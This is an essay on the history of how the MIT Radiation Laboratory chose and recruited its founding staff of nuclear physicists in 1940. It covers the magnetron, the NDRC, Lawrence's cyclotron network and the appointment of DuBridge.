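# How the MIT Radiation Laboratory Recruited Its Founding Staff from Nuclear Physics in 1940

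## Microwave radar and American nuclear physics in 1940

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, was the main American centre for research on microwave radar in the Second World War. It opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, and closed on 31 December 1945. About thirty physicists worked there by mid-December 1940. By August 1945 it had 3,897 employees, and equipment it designed accounted for nearly half of American wartime spending on radar.

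Few of the first recruits knew radar. Luis Alvarez recalled in *Alfred Lee Loomis*, his memoir of the man who chaired the committee behind the laboratory, that a set Loomis demonstrated that winter was the first working radar any of the founders had seen. Most of the recruits came from university nuclear physics laboratories, and many had helped build a cyclotron, a machine that uses a magnet and a radio-frequency voltage to accelerate charged particles in a spiral. Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron at the University of California in Berkeley, did much of the recruiting, drawing on people he or his friends already knew.

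### Radar and the cavity magnetron

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance to the target. An echo from an object 15 kilometres away, for example, arrives 100 microseconds after the pulse is sent. The antenna concentrates the waves into a beam, which gives the target's direction to within the width of the beam.

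A narrower radar beam locates a target more precisely. As a rule of thumb, the beam's angle in radians is the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A dish 75 centimetres across, small enough for the nose of an aircraft, gives a beam of about 8 degrees at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the sets that British night fighters could carry in 1940, a beam that narrow would require a dish more than 11 metres across. The fighters therefore flew with small antennas and very wide beams, and the echo from the ground hid any aircraft farther away than the fighter's altitude.

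Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States all understood the case for microwaves but lacked a powerful enough source. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so a radar set needs sixteen times the power to reach twice as far. Lack of power had already hampered US Army researchers, who worked on microwaves until 1936 and detected ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at 250 feet before reluctantly taking up the Navy's pulse methods at longer wavelengths. In 1940 the best American source at 10 centimetres was still the klystron, a vacuum tube that produced about one watt.

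John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, had by then solved the problem. In February 1940 they built the cavity magnetron, a copper block with a heated cathode at its centre and a ring of cavities around it. A magnet bends the paths of the electrons so that they sweep past the mouths of the cavities and set up an oscillation. The size of the cavities determines the frequency. The British told their American hosts to expect a thousand times the power of any microwave transmitter in the United States.

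Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) describes the test on Sunday 6 October 1940 at a Bell Laboratories site in Whippany, New Jersey. With a 10,000-volt supply and a 1,500-gauss electromagnet, the scientists got more than 10 kilowatts from a tube the size of a bar of soap. The usual figure for the Bell tests is about 15 kilowatts, roughly 15,000 times the klystron's output. Because radar range increases with the fourth root of transmitter power, that gain alone multiplies the range of an otherwise identical set by eleven.

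A transmitter tube is only part of a radar. The National Academies point out that the receiver, detector and other components also needed development before anyone could put a microwave set in an aircraft. This was work for a research laboratory, and in September 1940 the United States had none devoted to it.

### The Microwave Committee and its chairman

American radar belonged to the armed services, which kept it secret even from each other's suppliers and from most professional radio engineers, so civilian scientists needed a new way into the field. Alvarez blamed this secrecy for what he called the dismal state of American radar. His judgment is too harsh for radar at longer wavelengths. When British and American officials compared their radar in September 1940, they found that one of the main British systems and its US Navy counterpart worked on the same frequency and shared key features.

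Vannevar Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation. During the winter of 1939–40, he met with James Conant, president of Harvard, Karl Compton, president of MIT, and Frank Jewett, president of the National Academy of Sciences, to discuss how to organise scientists for war. On 12 June 1940, with France collapsing, Bush took a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to President Roosevelt, who approved it in a fifteen-minute meeting. An executive order followed on 27 June.

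Compton took charge of the NDRC's division for detection and instruments and chose Alfred Loomis to lead its microwave section, the Microwave Committee. Bell Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry, which would have to make the equipment, each had a representative on it from the start. Lawrence was also a member. Over the summer the committee surveyed American work. According to a short history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later MIT centre for radar research, it concluded that microwaves would do the job in theory but that nobody had a strong enough source. The Army had reached the same conclusion earlier.

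Loomis was 52 and had come to physics from Wall Street. He trained as a lawyer, invented an instrument for timing artillery shells as an Army officer in the First World War, and then made a fortune financing electric utilities. He spent part of it on a private laboratory in a stone mansion at Tuxedo Park, north-west of New York City, where he held conferences for visiting European physicists and brought guests in by private train. Compton gave a paper at one of these conferences in January 1928. During the Depression Loomis anonymously paid the *Physical Review*'s publication charges for physicists who could not afford them. His favourite cousin, Henry Stimson, was Secretary of War.

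In 1939 Loomis became friendly with Lawrence, who wanted money for a cyclotron with magnet poles 184 inches across. Loomis helped line up the leading American scientists behind the proposal, so the Rockefeller Foundation did not have to choose between rival camps. Berkeley Lab, as Lawrence's laboratory is now called, puts the foundation's grant in the spring of 1940 at $1.4 million; Alvarez remembered $2.5 million. The two men then looked for metal for the cyclotron. Loomis telephoned Edward Stettinius, the chairman of U.S. Steel, to say he was with someone Stettinius would like to meet, and soon Lawrence was making his pitch in Stettinius's office. On his visits to Berkeley, Loomis also sought out the younger staff and questioned them about their experiments, so by 1940 he knew some of the future recruits himself.

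Loomis's staff at Tuxedo Park had built a klystron radar that worked like a police speed trap, sending out a continuous wave and registering the change in frequency from a moving target. Alvarez counted it as one of two microwave radars in the country. Loomis dropped it once he understood what the magnetron could do.

How much credit Loomis deserves is disputed. Alvarez was a close friend, and his memoir reads like a friend's account. An American Scientist review (2002) of Jennet Conant's biography of Loomis objected to her calling the Rad Lab "Loomis's lab", since he visited only occasionally and had little to do with running it. But the same review calls his part in starting the laboratory critical, which is what matters for recruitment. In *Tuxedo Park* (2003), another review of the biography, the Rad Lab veteran Britton Chance counts Bush, James Conant, Compton and Lawrence among the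 scientists Loomis had won over. Three of those four had helped to plan the NDRC.

### From the Tizard Mission to the MIT contract

A British delegation led by Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Ministry of Aircraft Production, brought the magnetron to Washington. Its members arrived in late August and early September 1940. Alvarez explains that the British gave away the secret because everyone in Britain with the right skills was already fully occupied with the immediate problems of the war, leaving nobody to turn the tube into a radar system. Winston Churchill judged that American help would be worth the risk of sharing it. The US Army cleared the NDRC to talk to the visitors on 12 September, and the Navy did so four days later. Neither expected to learn much.

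Accounts differ on when the Americans first saw the device. In one, the radar scientist Edward Bowen showed it to members of the Microwave Committee on 19 September. According to American Scientist, Bowen and the physicist John Cockcroft took it out of a small wooden box in a sitting room at Tuxedo Park on the evening of 29 September. Both groups were certainly Loomis's guests that weekend, and they agreed there that the most urgent task was to develop a radar that would let night fighters find bombers.

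The committee also decided that the work needed a central laboratory with research physicists on its staff. It first thought of putting the laboratory at Bolling Field, an airfield in Washington. But the NDRC had no authority to run a laboratory and could only sign contracts with existing institutions. Bush and the committee separately surveyed the candidates, and both favored MIT, which had space, scientists and the capacity to expand quickly.

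This put Compton in an awkward position because he was both president of MIT and head of the NDRC division that would oversee the contract. He was also reluctant because he worried about the effect on the campus. The committee's members persuaded him to agree on 17 October, and he took no part in the formal decision. The National Academies date the committee's approval of the central laboratory to the following day. Civilian scientists would run it without reporting to the military, roughly as the British did. On 25 October the NDRC's steering committee approved a contract with initial funding of $455,000. That was five weeks after the first demonstration of the tube, even using the earlier date for it.

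The organisers took the name "Radiation Laboratory" from Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley as a disguise. Outsiders would assume that the staff did nuclear physics, which in 1940 seemed too immature to affect the war. The disguise was convincing partly because so many of the staff really were nuclear physicists. Loomis arranged the equipment through the firms on his committee, and Lawrence took charge of recruiting staff.

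### The cyclotron and the people who built it

Physicists who study the nucleus need fast particles to hit it with. In the 1920s the obvious way to get them was to apply a very high voltage, but above a certain voltage insulation fails and sparks jump. In 1929, in the Berkeley library, Lawrence thought of applying a modest voltage to the particles many times instead.

In a cyclotron, a particle of mass *m* and charge *q* moving at speed *v* across a magnetic field *B* travels in a circle of radius *mv/qB*. It completes each circle in a time of 2π*m/qB*, which does not depend on its speed. A faster particle follows a bigger circle in the same time, until it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. An alternating voltage of fixed frequency can therefore push the particle each time it crosses the gap at the edge of a hollow electrode, and the particle spirals outward as it gains energy.

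M. Stanley Livingston's *History of the Cyclotron* (1959) describes the first working cyclotron, which he built as Lawrence's graduate student. Its magnet poles were 4 inches across, and its voltage alternated 4 million times a second. With as little as 160 volts on the electrode, hydrogen ions received about 80 pushes and came out with 13,000 electronvolts. A stronger magnet raised this to 80,000 in January 1931, and an 11-inch machine soon passed a million. By 1939 Lawrence had a 60-inch cyclotron that produced particles of 16 million electronvolts. Machines of this size needed powerful radio oscillators, so their builders learned a good deal of high-power radio engineering.

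Little of this craft had been published. William Brobeck, an engineer who joined in 1937, wrote in *Early Days at the Radiation Laboratory* (1981) that the staff then knew very little about how the beam behaved inside most of the machine. They corrected the magnetic field by sliding metal plates of various shapes into the gaps and watching what happened. The wax seals leaked so often that each shift's record card had a printed diagram of the vacuum tank for marking the current leak. Almost everyone who used the cyclotron also repaired it, and when Brobeck proposed dividing the duties, Lawrence replied that "everyone was responsible for everything".

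Anyone who wanted a cyclotron was therefore wise to spend time in Berkeley or hire someone who had. Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel laureate in Paris, tried to build one alone, got the magnet design wrong and had to ask Berkeley for help. Japanese physicists copied a Berkeley machine so closely that they reproduced both its errors and the corrections. Within the United States, Lawrence's former students and staff took their skills to other universities. Livingston, who called himself "the first missionary", left for Cornell in July 1934 and later moved to MIT. By 1936 physicists were also building cyclotrons at Columbia, Princeton, Purdue, Chicago, Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Rochester. Harvard, Indiana and Washington University in St. Louis followed. Rochester's Lee DuBridge would become the Rad Lab's director.

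Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* concludes that almost every cyclotron laboratory in 1939 had a direct tie to Lawrence's. Berkeley Lab is describing its own history, but the Harvard cyclotron supports the claim. The Harvard Crimson reported in December 1939 that Kenneth Bainbridge, Jabez Street, Roger Hickman and John Livingood had planned and built it on Lawrence's basic design. Livingood had trained under Lawrence, working in the Berkeley laboratory for years, and he connected Lawrence to the other three.

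American nuclear physics was a small field within a small profession. American universities awarded about 150 physics doctorates a year just before the war, according to Optica, the optics society, and only two or three dozen a year until the 1920s, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Last Fifty Years* (1976). The total for the 1930s was therefore probably below 1,500, and the Rad Lab's first thirty physicists equalled a fifth of one year's graduates. Science News' *Sixteenth U. S. Cyclotron for University of Illinois* (1940) put the national count of cyclotrons at sixteen in the week that Compton agreed to take the laboratory. The Berkeley laboratory had grown from five people to 60 over the decade, according to Lynn Yarris's *The Rad Lab*. If each of the thirteen other American institutions with a cyclotron built or under way had about as many principal builders as Harvard,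 there were some fifty such builders outside Berkeley, few enough for Lawrence to know most of them by name.

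## Deciding to hire nuclear physicists instead of radio engineers

When Lawrence began recruiting in October 1940, he looked mainly among people who had built cyclotrons. The country's large radio industry, two military laboratories with working radar sets, and a group at MIT with some microwave experience seemed more obvious places to find radar designers. The Microwave Committee's members may never have compared these groups. No list of requirements from that autumn is known, and the fullest explanation comes from Alvarez, whom Lawrence hired, speaking a quarter of a century later in *Interview of Luis Alvarez by Charles Weiner* (1967).

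### Who else could have built the sets

Industrial engineers had a strong claim to the work. Bell Telephone Laboratories offered to house the new laboratory and cited its experience managing similar research in the First World War. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, Bush, Loomis and Edward Bowles, the committee's secretary, pressed for a university instead.

Bell had relevant experience to support its offer. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* reports that in 1933 three Bell scientists published a method of detecting aircraft by radio interference, and that the following year RCA engineers toured conferences with a low-power microwave device for preventing collisions. Both companies could also make vacuum tubes in quantity, which no university knew how to do.

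But the committee needed the engineers where they were. Stever (2002), a physicist who joined the Rad Lab in June 1941, recalls in his memoir, *In War and Peace*, that the firms represented on the Microwave Committee were soon building components for the new magnetrons. Every engineer who moved to MIT would have left a gap in that work. A laboratory at Bell would also have required the other firms to share their ideas with a competitor. This may have influenced Bush and Loomis, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Universities had radio engineers too, among them Frederick Terman of Stanford, who later ran a wartime laboratory for jamming enemy radar.

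The Army and Navy staff knew more than anyone else in the country about making radar work. At the Naval Research Laboratory, the physicist Robert Page spent 1935 designing a receiver that shut down during each outgoing pulse, several thousand times a second, and recovered in time to amplify the echo. He then invented a duplexer, which lets the transmitter and receiver share one antenna. In 1939 the laboratory's radar went to sea on the battleship *New York*, where it detected ships at ten miles and aircraft at fifty and survived the shock of the guns firing. By 1940 the Army had a short-range set for aiming searchlights and guns, and a long-range set for early warning.

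The services had few radar staff, however, and could not spare them. American radar had begun as the part-time work of about half a dozen scientists. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told Bush that the approach of war would force military laboratories to concentrate on procurement and leave gaps in research for the NDRC to fill. Hiring the services' staff would have delayed sets that the fleet was waiting for. They also had not worked on the problem the committee cared about most, putting radar in aircraft. According to Invention & Technology, the service laboratories had not tried this because their antennas were so bulky and they saw little prospect of shrinking them.

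Bowles's group was the most readily available. He had built up MIT's teaching in radio and communications since the 1920s, and by 1930 his programme had more than thirty students a year. Between 1926 and 1937 he directed a research station on a private estate at Round Hill, Massachusetts, where his colleagues studied how radio waves travel through fog. From 1937 he led a project, funded by the Civil Aeronautics Authority and Sperry, to guide landing aircraft along overlapping radio beams. A cathode-ray tube in the cockpit showed the pilot the path. The project drew on microwave research by his colleague Wilmer Barrow, and by 1939 it had led to experiments in detecting aircraft at ultra-high frequencies. Loomis's laboratory helped pay for these experiments.

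Bowles's group worked at MIT, where the laboratory would open. Its members knew microwaves, and Loomis knew them, but the group was too small. It consisted of a few faculty members and their graduate students, and the committee wanted dozens of researchers within weeks. The founders drew on the group but did not build the laboratory around it. Some of the people Bowles had trained went into wartime radar work, and Bowles himself later felt marginalised at the laboratory.

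Nuclear physicists were easier to get because the armed forces had no other use for them yet. Lawrence had learned this firsthand. Alvarez recalled that in about the spring of 1940, he and Lawrence drove to the Mare Island naval yard to offer radioactive sodium from the cyclotron, which they thought the Navy might use to X-ray large metal castings. The sodium loses half its activity every 15 hours, so the yard would have needed regular deliveries by truck from Berkeley, in lead boxes. The officer they met had never heard of Lawrence and already had ten grams of radium. Lawrence left believing that the military was managing well without him.

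Nuclear fission, which German chemists had discovered at the end of 1938, did not seem to offer war work either. The physicists Alvarez knew thought that a chain reaction needed slow neutrons, because uranium captures these far more readily than fast ones. Slow neutrons seemed too slow to spread an explosion through the material, so the physicists expected a reactor to produce only heat, which coal could supply more cheaply. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in Birmingham that spring that fast neutrons could set off a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235. Few American experimenters knew this in October 1940, and those who went to MIT did not think they were abandoning more urgent work.

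### What the British visitors advised

Alvarez traced Lawrence's change of mind to a meeting with Tizard and John Cockcroft, who told Lawrence how much British nuclear physicists had done for radar. Cockcroft was himself a persuasive example, since in 1932 he and Ernest Walton had been the first to split atomic nuclei with artificially accelerated particles, ahead of Lawrence's laboratory.

Invention & Technology suggests that this account of British methods may have been more important than anything else the mission brought, including the magnetron. The British had set up a well-funded laboratory, put young civilian scientists in charge of much of it and let them work without rigid organisation charts or barriers between projects. They also sent equipment into service with known faults, which the chief scientist, Robert Watson-Watt, defended by saying that "the second best comes too late,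 the best never comes". Nuclear physicists who had kept cyclotrons running with wax seals and bits of sheet metal were used to working this way.

Two Americans saw the British system for themselves in 1943. Stever found that university people led many of the service laboratories and that younger faculty and graduate students staffed them. Alvarez found that the physicists he knew by name from Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory, such as Philip Dee and Herbert Skinner, held senior posts in radar. Both reports confirm British practice by the middle of the war, but they are weaker evidence of what the British visitors said at Tuxedo Park in 1940.

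Alvarez remembered a description of what had worked in Britain, but it is unclear whether Cockcroft or Edward Bowen also advised the Americans to hire university physicists. The distinction probably mattered little to Lawrence, who needed only to hear that people like his own had succeeded.

The British example was also an imperfect precedent for Lawrence's proposal to start with nuclear physicists. Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, and a small team that included Bowen had got radar working in 1935, before most of the nuclear physicists arrived. Britain had therefore added them to a group that already understood radar.

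### From 13 metres to 10 centimetres

How much cyclotron experience helped depends on how much the radio engineering had in common. The frequency at which a particle circles in a cyclotron is the inverse of the time for one orbit, so *f = qB/(2πm)*. A proton has a charge of 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs and a mass of 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. In a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla,

*f* = (1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 1.5) / (2π × 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷) ≈ 23 million cycles a second,

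or 23 megahertz (MHz). The corresponding wavelength is 13 metres. Radar at 10 centimetres works at 3,000 MHz, about 130 times higher. Berkeley's machines often accelerated deuterons, which have twice the proton's mass and so circle at half the frequency, and for them the gap is about 260. Navy radar at 200 MHz was a good deal closer, but its designers still had a factor of 15 to cover.

Circuits behave differently at 3,000 MHz than at 23 MHz. At 23 MHz, a 10-centimetre wire is less than a hundredth of a wavelength long, so the current is nearly the same along its whole length and engineers can use ordinary coils and capacitors. At 3,000 MHz, the same wire is a full wavelength long. The current flows in opposite directions in different parts of the wire, and much of the power escapes as radiation, so engineers have to send the waves down hollow metal pipes, called waveguides, and use metal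 cavities instead of coils.

Ordinary vacuum tubes also fail at microwave frequencies. An electron starting from rest takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross a one-millimetre gap under 100 volts. That is less than 1% of a cycle at 23 MHz, so a control electrode can vary the current in step with the signal. At 3,000 MHz it is a whole cycle, so the signal reverses and returns before the electron arrives. Invention & Technology puts the practical limit for some receiver tubes at about 900 MHz, above which the Rad Lab had to use silicon crystals.

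The physicists' experience with large amounts of radio power, high voltages, vacuum systems and magnets did carry over, as did their understanding of how charged particles move through electric and magnetic fields. That understanding applied directly to the magnetron. For an electron in the 1,500-gauss field that Bell used in its first test, the cyclotron formula gives a frequency of about 4,200 MHz, the same order of magnitude as the tube's output. The formula does not explain the magnetron, because the cavities fix the exact frequency. But a cyclotron builder would have found the problem familiar, and one of the new laboratory's early jobs was to find out why the tube worked.

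Experience with pulse electronics also carried over. A nuclear physicist detects a particle as a brief electrical pulse, which has to be amplified, sorted from the background and counted. Alvarez argued that this was close to what a radar receiver does, and that few radio engineers had thought much about amplifying pulses. One possible reason is that an amplifier designed for broadcasting would smear out a one-microsecond pulse, which contains frequencies spread over roughly a million hertz, about a hundred times the width of an ordinary broadcast channel.

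His claim needs some qualification. Television engineers, many of them at RCA, already worked with wide bands and sharp pulses, and Page had secretly solved the problem for naval radar five years earlier. The physicists' electronics were also not always fast. In the late 1930s Alvarez devised a way of selecting slow neutrons by switching the cyclotron beam on and off and timing the detector to come on after the fast neutrons had passed. As in radar, the delay carried the information. But after failing to build a modulator that would switch the beam quickly, he used the 60-cycle mains supply, which gave bursts of about 1/120 of a second. A radar pulse of that length would be about 2,500 kilometres long. His detectors were also too slow to use much shorter bursts. He arrived at MIT used to thinking about pulses and delays, but with little practice at the speeds radar required.

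The physicists had to learn about microwave antennas as well as waveguides and crystal detectors, suppress electrical noise, and stop the magnetron from jumping between frequencies. *Edwin McMillan* (McMillan, 1972), an interview with the other physicist whom Lawrence took from Berkeley, describes his first months. He tried to invent new tubes for generating microwaves but produced nothing very useful. He then tried to build a switch to protect the receiver while the transmitter was on, using a beam of electrons inside a resonant cavity, but nobody developed it further.

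Flying exposed another weakness. The early sets were laboratory apparatus, which McMillan considered too fragile for an aircraft, and flights often ended early because a wire had broken. He regarded such breakages as inexcusable because people already knew how to make sturdier components. Before one flight he dropped a modulator a couple of inches onto the table, which infuriated its builders, though it still worked. The Navy's radar staff had put a set through gunfire the year before the Rad Lab opened, so the laboratory might have known how to make sturdier sets from the start if it had hired some of them.

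On balance, the frequency gap weakens the case for radio engineers more than it strengthens the case for physicists. Hardly anyone in the United States had built high-power equipment at 10 centimetres before the magnetron arrived, and an engineer expert at 1.5 metres would have had to relearn much of the subject too. The founders could therefore give more weight to who was available and who learned quickly.

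### What the recruiters looked for

Seven qualities come up in accounts of the founding staff. There is no known document from 1940 in which Lawrence, Loomis or the committee made any of them a condition of hiring. Pre-war publications show that the recruits had some of these skills, but not that anyone hired them for that reason.

The best-supported of the physicists' qualities is their experience with high-power radio and vacuum equipment. Alvarez named it in 1967, and the pre-war history supports him. According to Berkeley Lab, Lawrence found David Sloan at General Electric's research laboratory and persuaded him to come to Berkeley as a graduate student, where Sloan and Livingston built a powerful radio-frequency oscillator. In the late 1930s Sloan developed the resnatron, a tube that generated centimetre waves. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science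 for National Defense*, notes that Loomis took a particular interest in the resnatron after his appointment to the Microwave Committee, when it seemed a promising source for radar. Loomis therefore had some reason to associate Lawrence's laboratory with microwaves before he saw a magnetron.

The evidence on fast electronics again comes from Alvarez's recollection, with some support from other Berkeley people. Salisbury, in *The Lawrence Years*, describes joining Lawrence's laboratory after building commercial broadcast transmitters. In his first three weeks he designed an amplifier to drive the main cyclotron oscillator and worked on flip-flops, circuits that switch between two states, for counting particles. His case also shows that the work of radio engineers and nuclear physicists overlapped more than their job titles suggest. Lawrence had been hiring radio men for years and turning them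 into cyclotron builders.

Almost every cyclotron physicist seems to have been able to build his own apparatus, though nobody seems to have written down in 1940 that recruits should have this skill. In *Interview of Milton White by Charles Weiner* (1972), White, a future member of the Rad Lab, describes building a cloud chamber at Berkeley in the early 1930s. He wanted to photograph protons scattering off one another in the chamber, a vessel in which particles leave visible trails of droplets. The mechanics were busy, so he machined the brass casting himself on an old lathe in the student shop and finished the chamber in about a month. The protons had to arrive just after the gas expanded, so he fitted a switch that turned on the cyclotron's oscillator when the chamber's moving diaphragm struck it. He also needed a $19 phase shifter, and it took him a couple of months to get the department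 to buy one.

White had started out as a radio enthusiast. He built his first crystal set at about the age of ten, later ran an unlicensed transmitter, and began college in engineering. He switched to physics after getting full marks on every problem set and exam in a year-long course on electrical power, which convinced him that the subject was too easy. His story suggests that university physics departments had attracted some of the people a radio company would have wanted.

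Historians have emphasised teamwork more than the participants did. Seidel credits Lawrence with showing at Berkeley that he could organise people to work together for long hours running large machines while each also did his own research. White remembered that when the cyclotron went wrong, Lawrence would call everyone in and ask for ideas, sometimes after telling them off. Salisbury believed that his first weeks were a test of whether he could get on with the others, so Lawrence may well have selected people for teamwork before the war. But Alvarez said that before the war physicists still built their own detectors and thought of them as their own, even if they lent them freely.

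There is little evidence that youth was a deliberate criterion. The British example favoured young scientists, and Alvarez was 29 and McMillan 33. But Lee DuBridge, dean of the faculty at Rochester since 1938, was 39, and Isidor Rabi of Columbia was 42. The profession had grown so quickly that most physicists were young, so Lawrence could have ended up with a young staff even if he had ignored age.

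Availability mattered, though here too the details come from memory. According to Alvarez, the founders first planned for physicists to learn the latest techniques at MIT, then go home and work on receivers or modulators part-time, alongside their teaching and cyclotron research. That was much less to ask of a professor in the middle of a term. The plan lasted only a week or two, because the work moved so fast that anyone who went home for a few weeks would have come back out of date. Lawrence told McMillan he would be away for only a few months, but McMillan never believed it. DuBridge took leave from Rochester and moved his family to Massachusetts.

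The last quality was having someone to vouch for you. Seidel attributes Lawrence's success in assembling the team to his wide contacts among physicists, above all accelerator builders. These contacts often went back years. Lawrence had arranged the fellowship that took White to Princeton, where he set up a cyclotron. According to the introduction to *Lee Alvin DuBridge Oral History Interview* (1981), DuBridge had taken up nuclear physics under the influence of Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Donald Cooksey. By the autumn of 1938, DuBridge's Rochester machine was producing protons of about five million electronvolts. Lawrence did not need references for such people because he had watched them build a difficult machine and get it to work.

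When Loomis asked Lawrence to find people, Lawrence may simply have turned to those he trusted, and the seven qualities may be Alvarez's later explanation of why they had been suitable. The technical reasons are sound enough that they could also have partly guided the choice. An explanation based only on cyclotron work fits Rabi poorly, since he had made his name by measuring the magnetic properties of nuclei with molecular beams, but he did share the radio background. In *Interview of I. I. Rabi by Stephen White* (1980), he described the licensed station he had assembled at home in Brooklyn before he was fourteen, making most of the equipment himself.

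## Approaching and signing the first recruits

Lawrence was the obvious person to direct the laboratory, but he turned the job down, perhaps because moving to MIT would have meant leaving others to build his 184-inch cyclotron, which he had found the money for only that spring. He proposed Lee DuBridge instead, and the two then began asking other physicists to join.

### The choice of a director

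On Tuesday 15 October 1940, Lawrence telephoned DuBridge in Rochester from New York, where he was staying with Loomis. "I can't tell you about it," he said, but he promised that it was important. DuBridge took the train that evening and met Lawrence and Loomis at the Hotel Commodore the next day. He agreed to become technical director, a title soon shortened to director. He accepted before Compton agreed, on 17 October, to house the laboratory, and before the NDRC approved a contract on the 25th.

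Greenstein (1997), in *Lee Alvin DuBridge*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, dates the appointment to November and says that DuBridge took it "under pressure from Lawrence and Loomis". The later date probably refers to his arrival at MIT. The claim of pressure is plausible, since he had an evening to catch a train and a day to decide.

DuBridge had never worked on radar. He had spent fifteen years studying how light knocks electrons out of metals, and he turned to nuclear physics only after Rochester made him head of its physics department in 1934, at the age of 33. The cyclotron his group built there suggests what Lawrence saw in him. According to Greenstein, the group borrowed metal for the magnet, got the generating equipment and high-power oscillator tubes free, and raised $4,000 from local donors to pay for the rest. Harvard's cyclotron cost about $40,000, according to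 *Bainbridge, Kenneth (Ken) Tompkins*, an encyclopedia entry on one of its builders. The figures are not directly comparable, because Rochester's leaves out the donated equipment, but DuBridge had shown that he could get a complicated machine built quickly with whatever was available.

He had also managed a group at Rochester that included both physicists and electrical engineers, which was good preparation for a laboratory that would depend on Bell, General Electric and the other firms for its parts. He had hired well, bringing the physicists Frederick Seitz and Milton Plesset to Rochester and helping Victor Weisskopf escape Nazi-dominated Europe.

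DuBridge later described his work at the Rad Lab as largely administrative and claimed not to have understood its complicated circuits. He was too modest about the circuits, since in 1931 he had published a design for an amplifier for very small currents that other laboratories used for years. But he was right that the job was largely administrative. The founders wanted a director whom other physicists would agree to work for, and they could learn about radar from Edward Bowen, who had stayed on from the British mission.

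Apart from Lawrence himself, DuBridge is the only known candidate for director. The two were friends. Lawrence had advised DuBridge on building cyclotrons, and in the autumn of 1940 they were already organising a conference together. These ties made the search very quick, but without other known candidates there is no way to tell whether DuBridge was the best person available or only the best among Lawrence's friends.

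### Recruiting for work that nobody could describe

DuBridge and Lawrence began looking for staff immediately. They went to Princeton to see Louis Turner, who had published a long review of research on nuclear fission that January. DuBridge, a dean at Rochester, then attended a seminar at Indiana University, where he sounded out Isidor Rabi of Columbia and Wheeler Loomis, the head of physics at the University of Illinois (no relation to Alfred Loomis). Physicists often travelled to seminars, so the three could meet there without attracting attention.

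The magnetron was a British military secret, so the recruiters could not explain the work to anyone who had not yet promised secrecy. Lawrence could tell DuBridge only that the work was important. This made recruiting awkward, because a physicist would ordinarily want to know what a job was before leaving a university in the middle of term.

A personal request worked because a physicist who knew nothing about the job could still judge the person asking. Lawrence had won the Nobel Prize the year before, and he knew what DuBridge would be giving up. DuBridge would have remembered it if his friend had called him to New York for something trivial, so he had good reason to think that the work mattered. The same telephone call from a stranger might not have persuaded him to make the trip.

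Edward Purcell, a young Harvard physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, described this kind of trust from the recruit's side. In *Edward M. Purcell* (Bryant, 1991), an interview for the electrical engineers' history centre, he said he felt great loyalty to Kenneth Bainbridge, his doctoral supervisor, and would have trusted Bainbridge to judge whether Purcell could be useful. Purcell did not know enough about the work to judge that himself, but Bainbridge knew both him and the work.

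The founders asked recruits for a small commitment first, told them more, and only then asked for a larger one. DuBridge had agreed only to an overnight train trip before he learned anything about the work. He gave his answer after meeting Lawrence and Loomis in person, when they presumably told him what he would be directing. At the end of October, other recruits signed a promise of secrecy before hearing the details, but signing did not commit them to taking the job.

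Some later recruits knew less about the work when they joined. Goldstein (1991), in *Russell D. O'Neal*, interviewed a physicist who turned the laboratory down in spring 1942 and then changed his mind, still without knowing what it did. By then the country was at war, which made it easier to believe secret work was worth doing.

An invitation also became more attractive as more people accepted, and a recruiter could name those who had joined without revealing what the work was. In *Interview of Luis Alvarez* (Weiner, 1967), Alvarez said that physicists want to work with the people they most admire, and that a field becomes exciting when the best people move into it. He thought this process reinforced itself, as the best physicists drew in the next best. He was explaining why he lost interest in nuclear physics after he reached MIT, but the same motive would have helped a recruiter who could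 mention Lawrence, DuBridge and Rabi.

Nobody could compel a physicist to join the Rad Lab, but a young one whose professor asked him to go would have found it awkward to refuse. Purcell said he "got drafted, as it were", and Norman Ramsey, who had recently taken his doctorate under Rabi, said he was "somewhat drafted". Both were joking, but the country was also beginning its first peacetime draft that autumn. Some sixteen million American men registered for it on 16 October, the day DuBridge accepted.

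### The National Roster

The government was building a more formal way of finding scientists. In the summer of 1940, the National Resources Planning Board and the Civil Service Commission set up the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel under Leonard Carmichael, a psychologist and the president of Tufts College. Its staff sent questionnaires to members of professional societies and coded the answers on punched cards. An agency that needed physicists with vacuum tube experience, for example, could ask for a list of everyone who had reported it.

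The roster could include people whom Lawrence and his friends had never met, a large advantage over relying on Lawrence's contacts. A capable physicist at a small college or in a company's testing department might have filled in a questionnaire but had no friend at Berkeley, Columbia or Harvard. Anyone worried that the Rad Lab's founders were choosing from too small a circle would have wanted them to consult it.

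The roster was less useful for hiring thirty people in a few weeks. In October 1940 it was only a few months old, and its staff were still collecting names. Its cards recorded what people had studied and what they said they could do, but not how good they were at it, whereas Lawrence already knew who had got a cyclotron to work. Secrecy would also have kept anyone writing to the people on the roster from saying what the work was, and a letter from an unfamiliar official would have been a weaker reason to leave home than a call from a friend.

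There is no sign that Lawrence or DuBridge consulted the roster that autumn. They could have used both methods, picking unfamiliar names from the cards and asking people they trusted about them. This would have taken some time, but it would have made more sense as the laboratory grew and the recruiters ran out of candidates they knew personally.

### The conference at MIT

The Conference on Applied Nuclear Physics ran at MIT from Monday 28 October to Saturday 2 November and drew about 600 scientists. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's short history, which draws on a 1990 article by Theodore Saad, those attending noticed an unusual emphasis on microwaves and a large number of private meetings, and by the end of the week the Radiation Laboratory had signed up its core staff.

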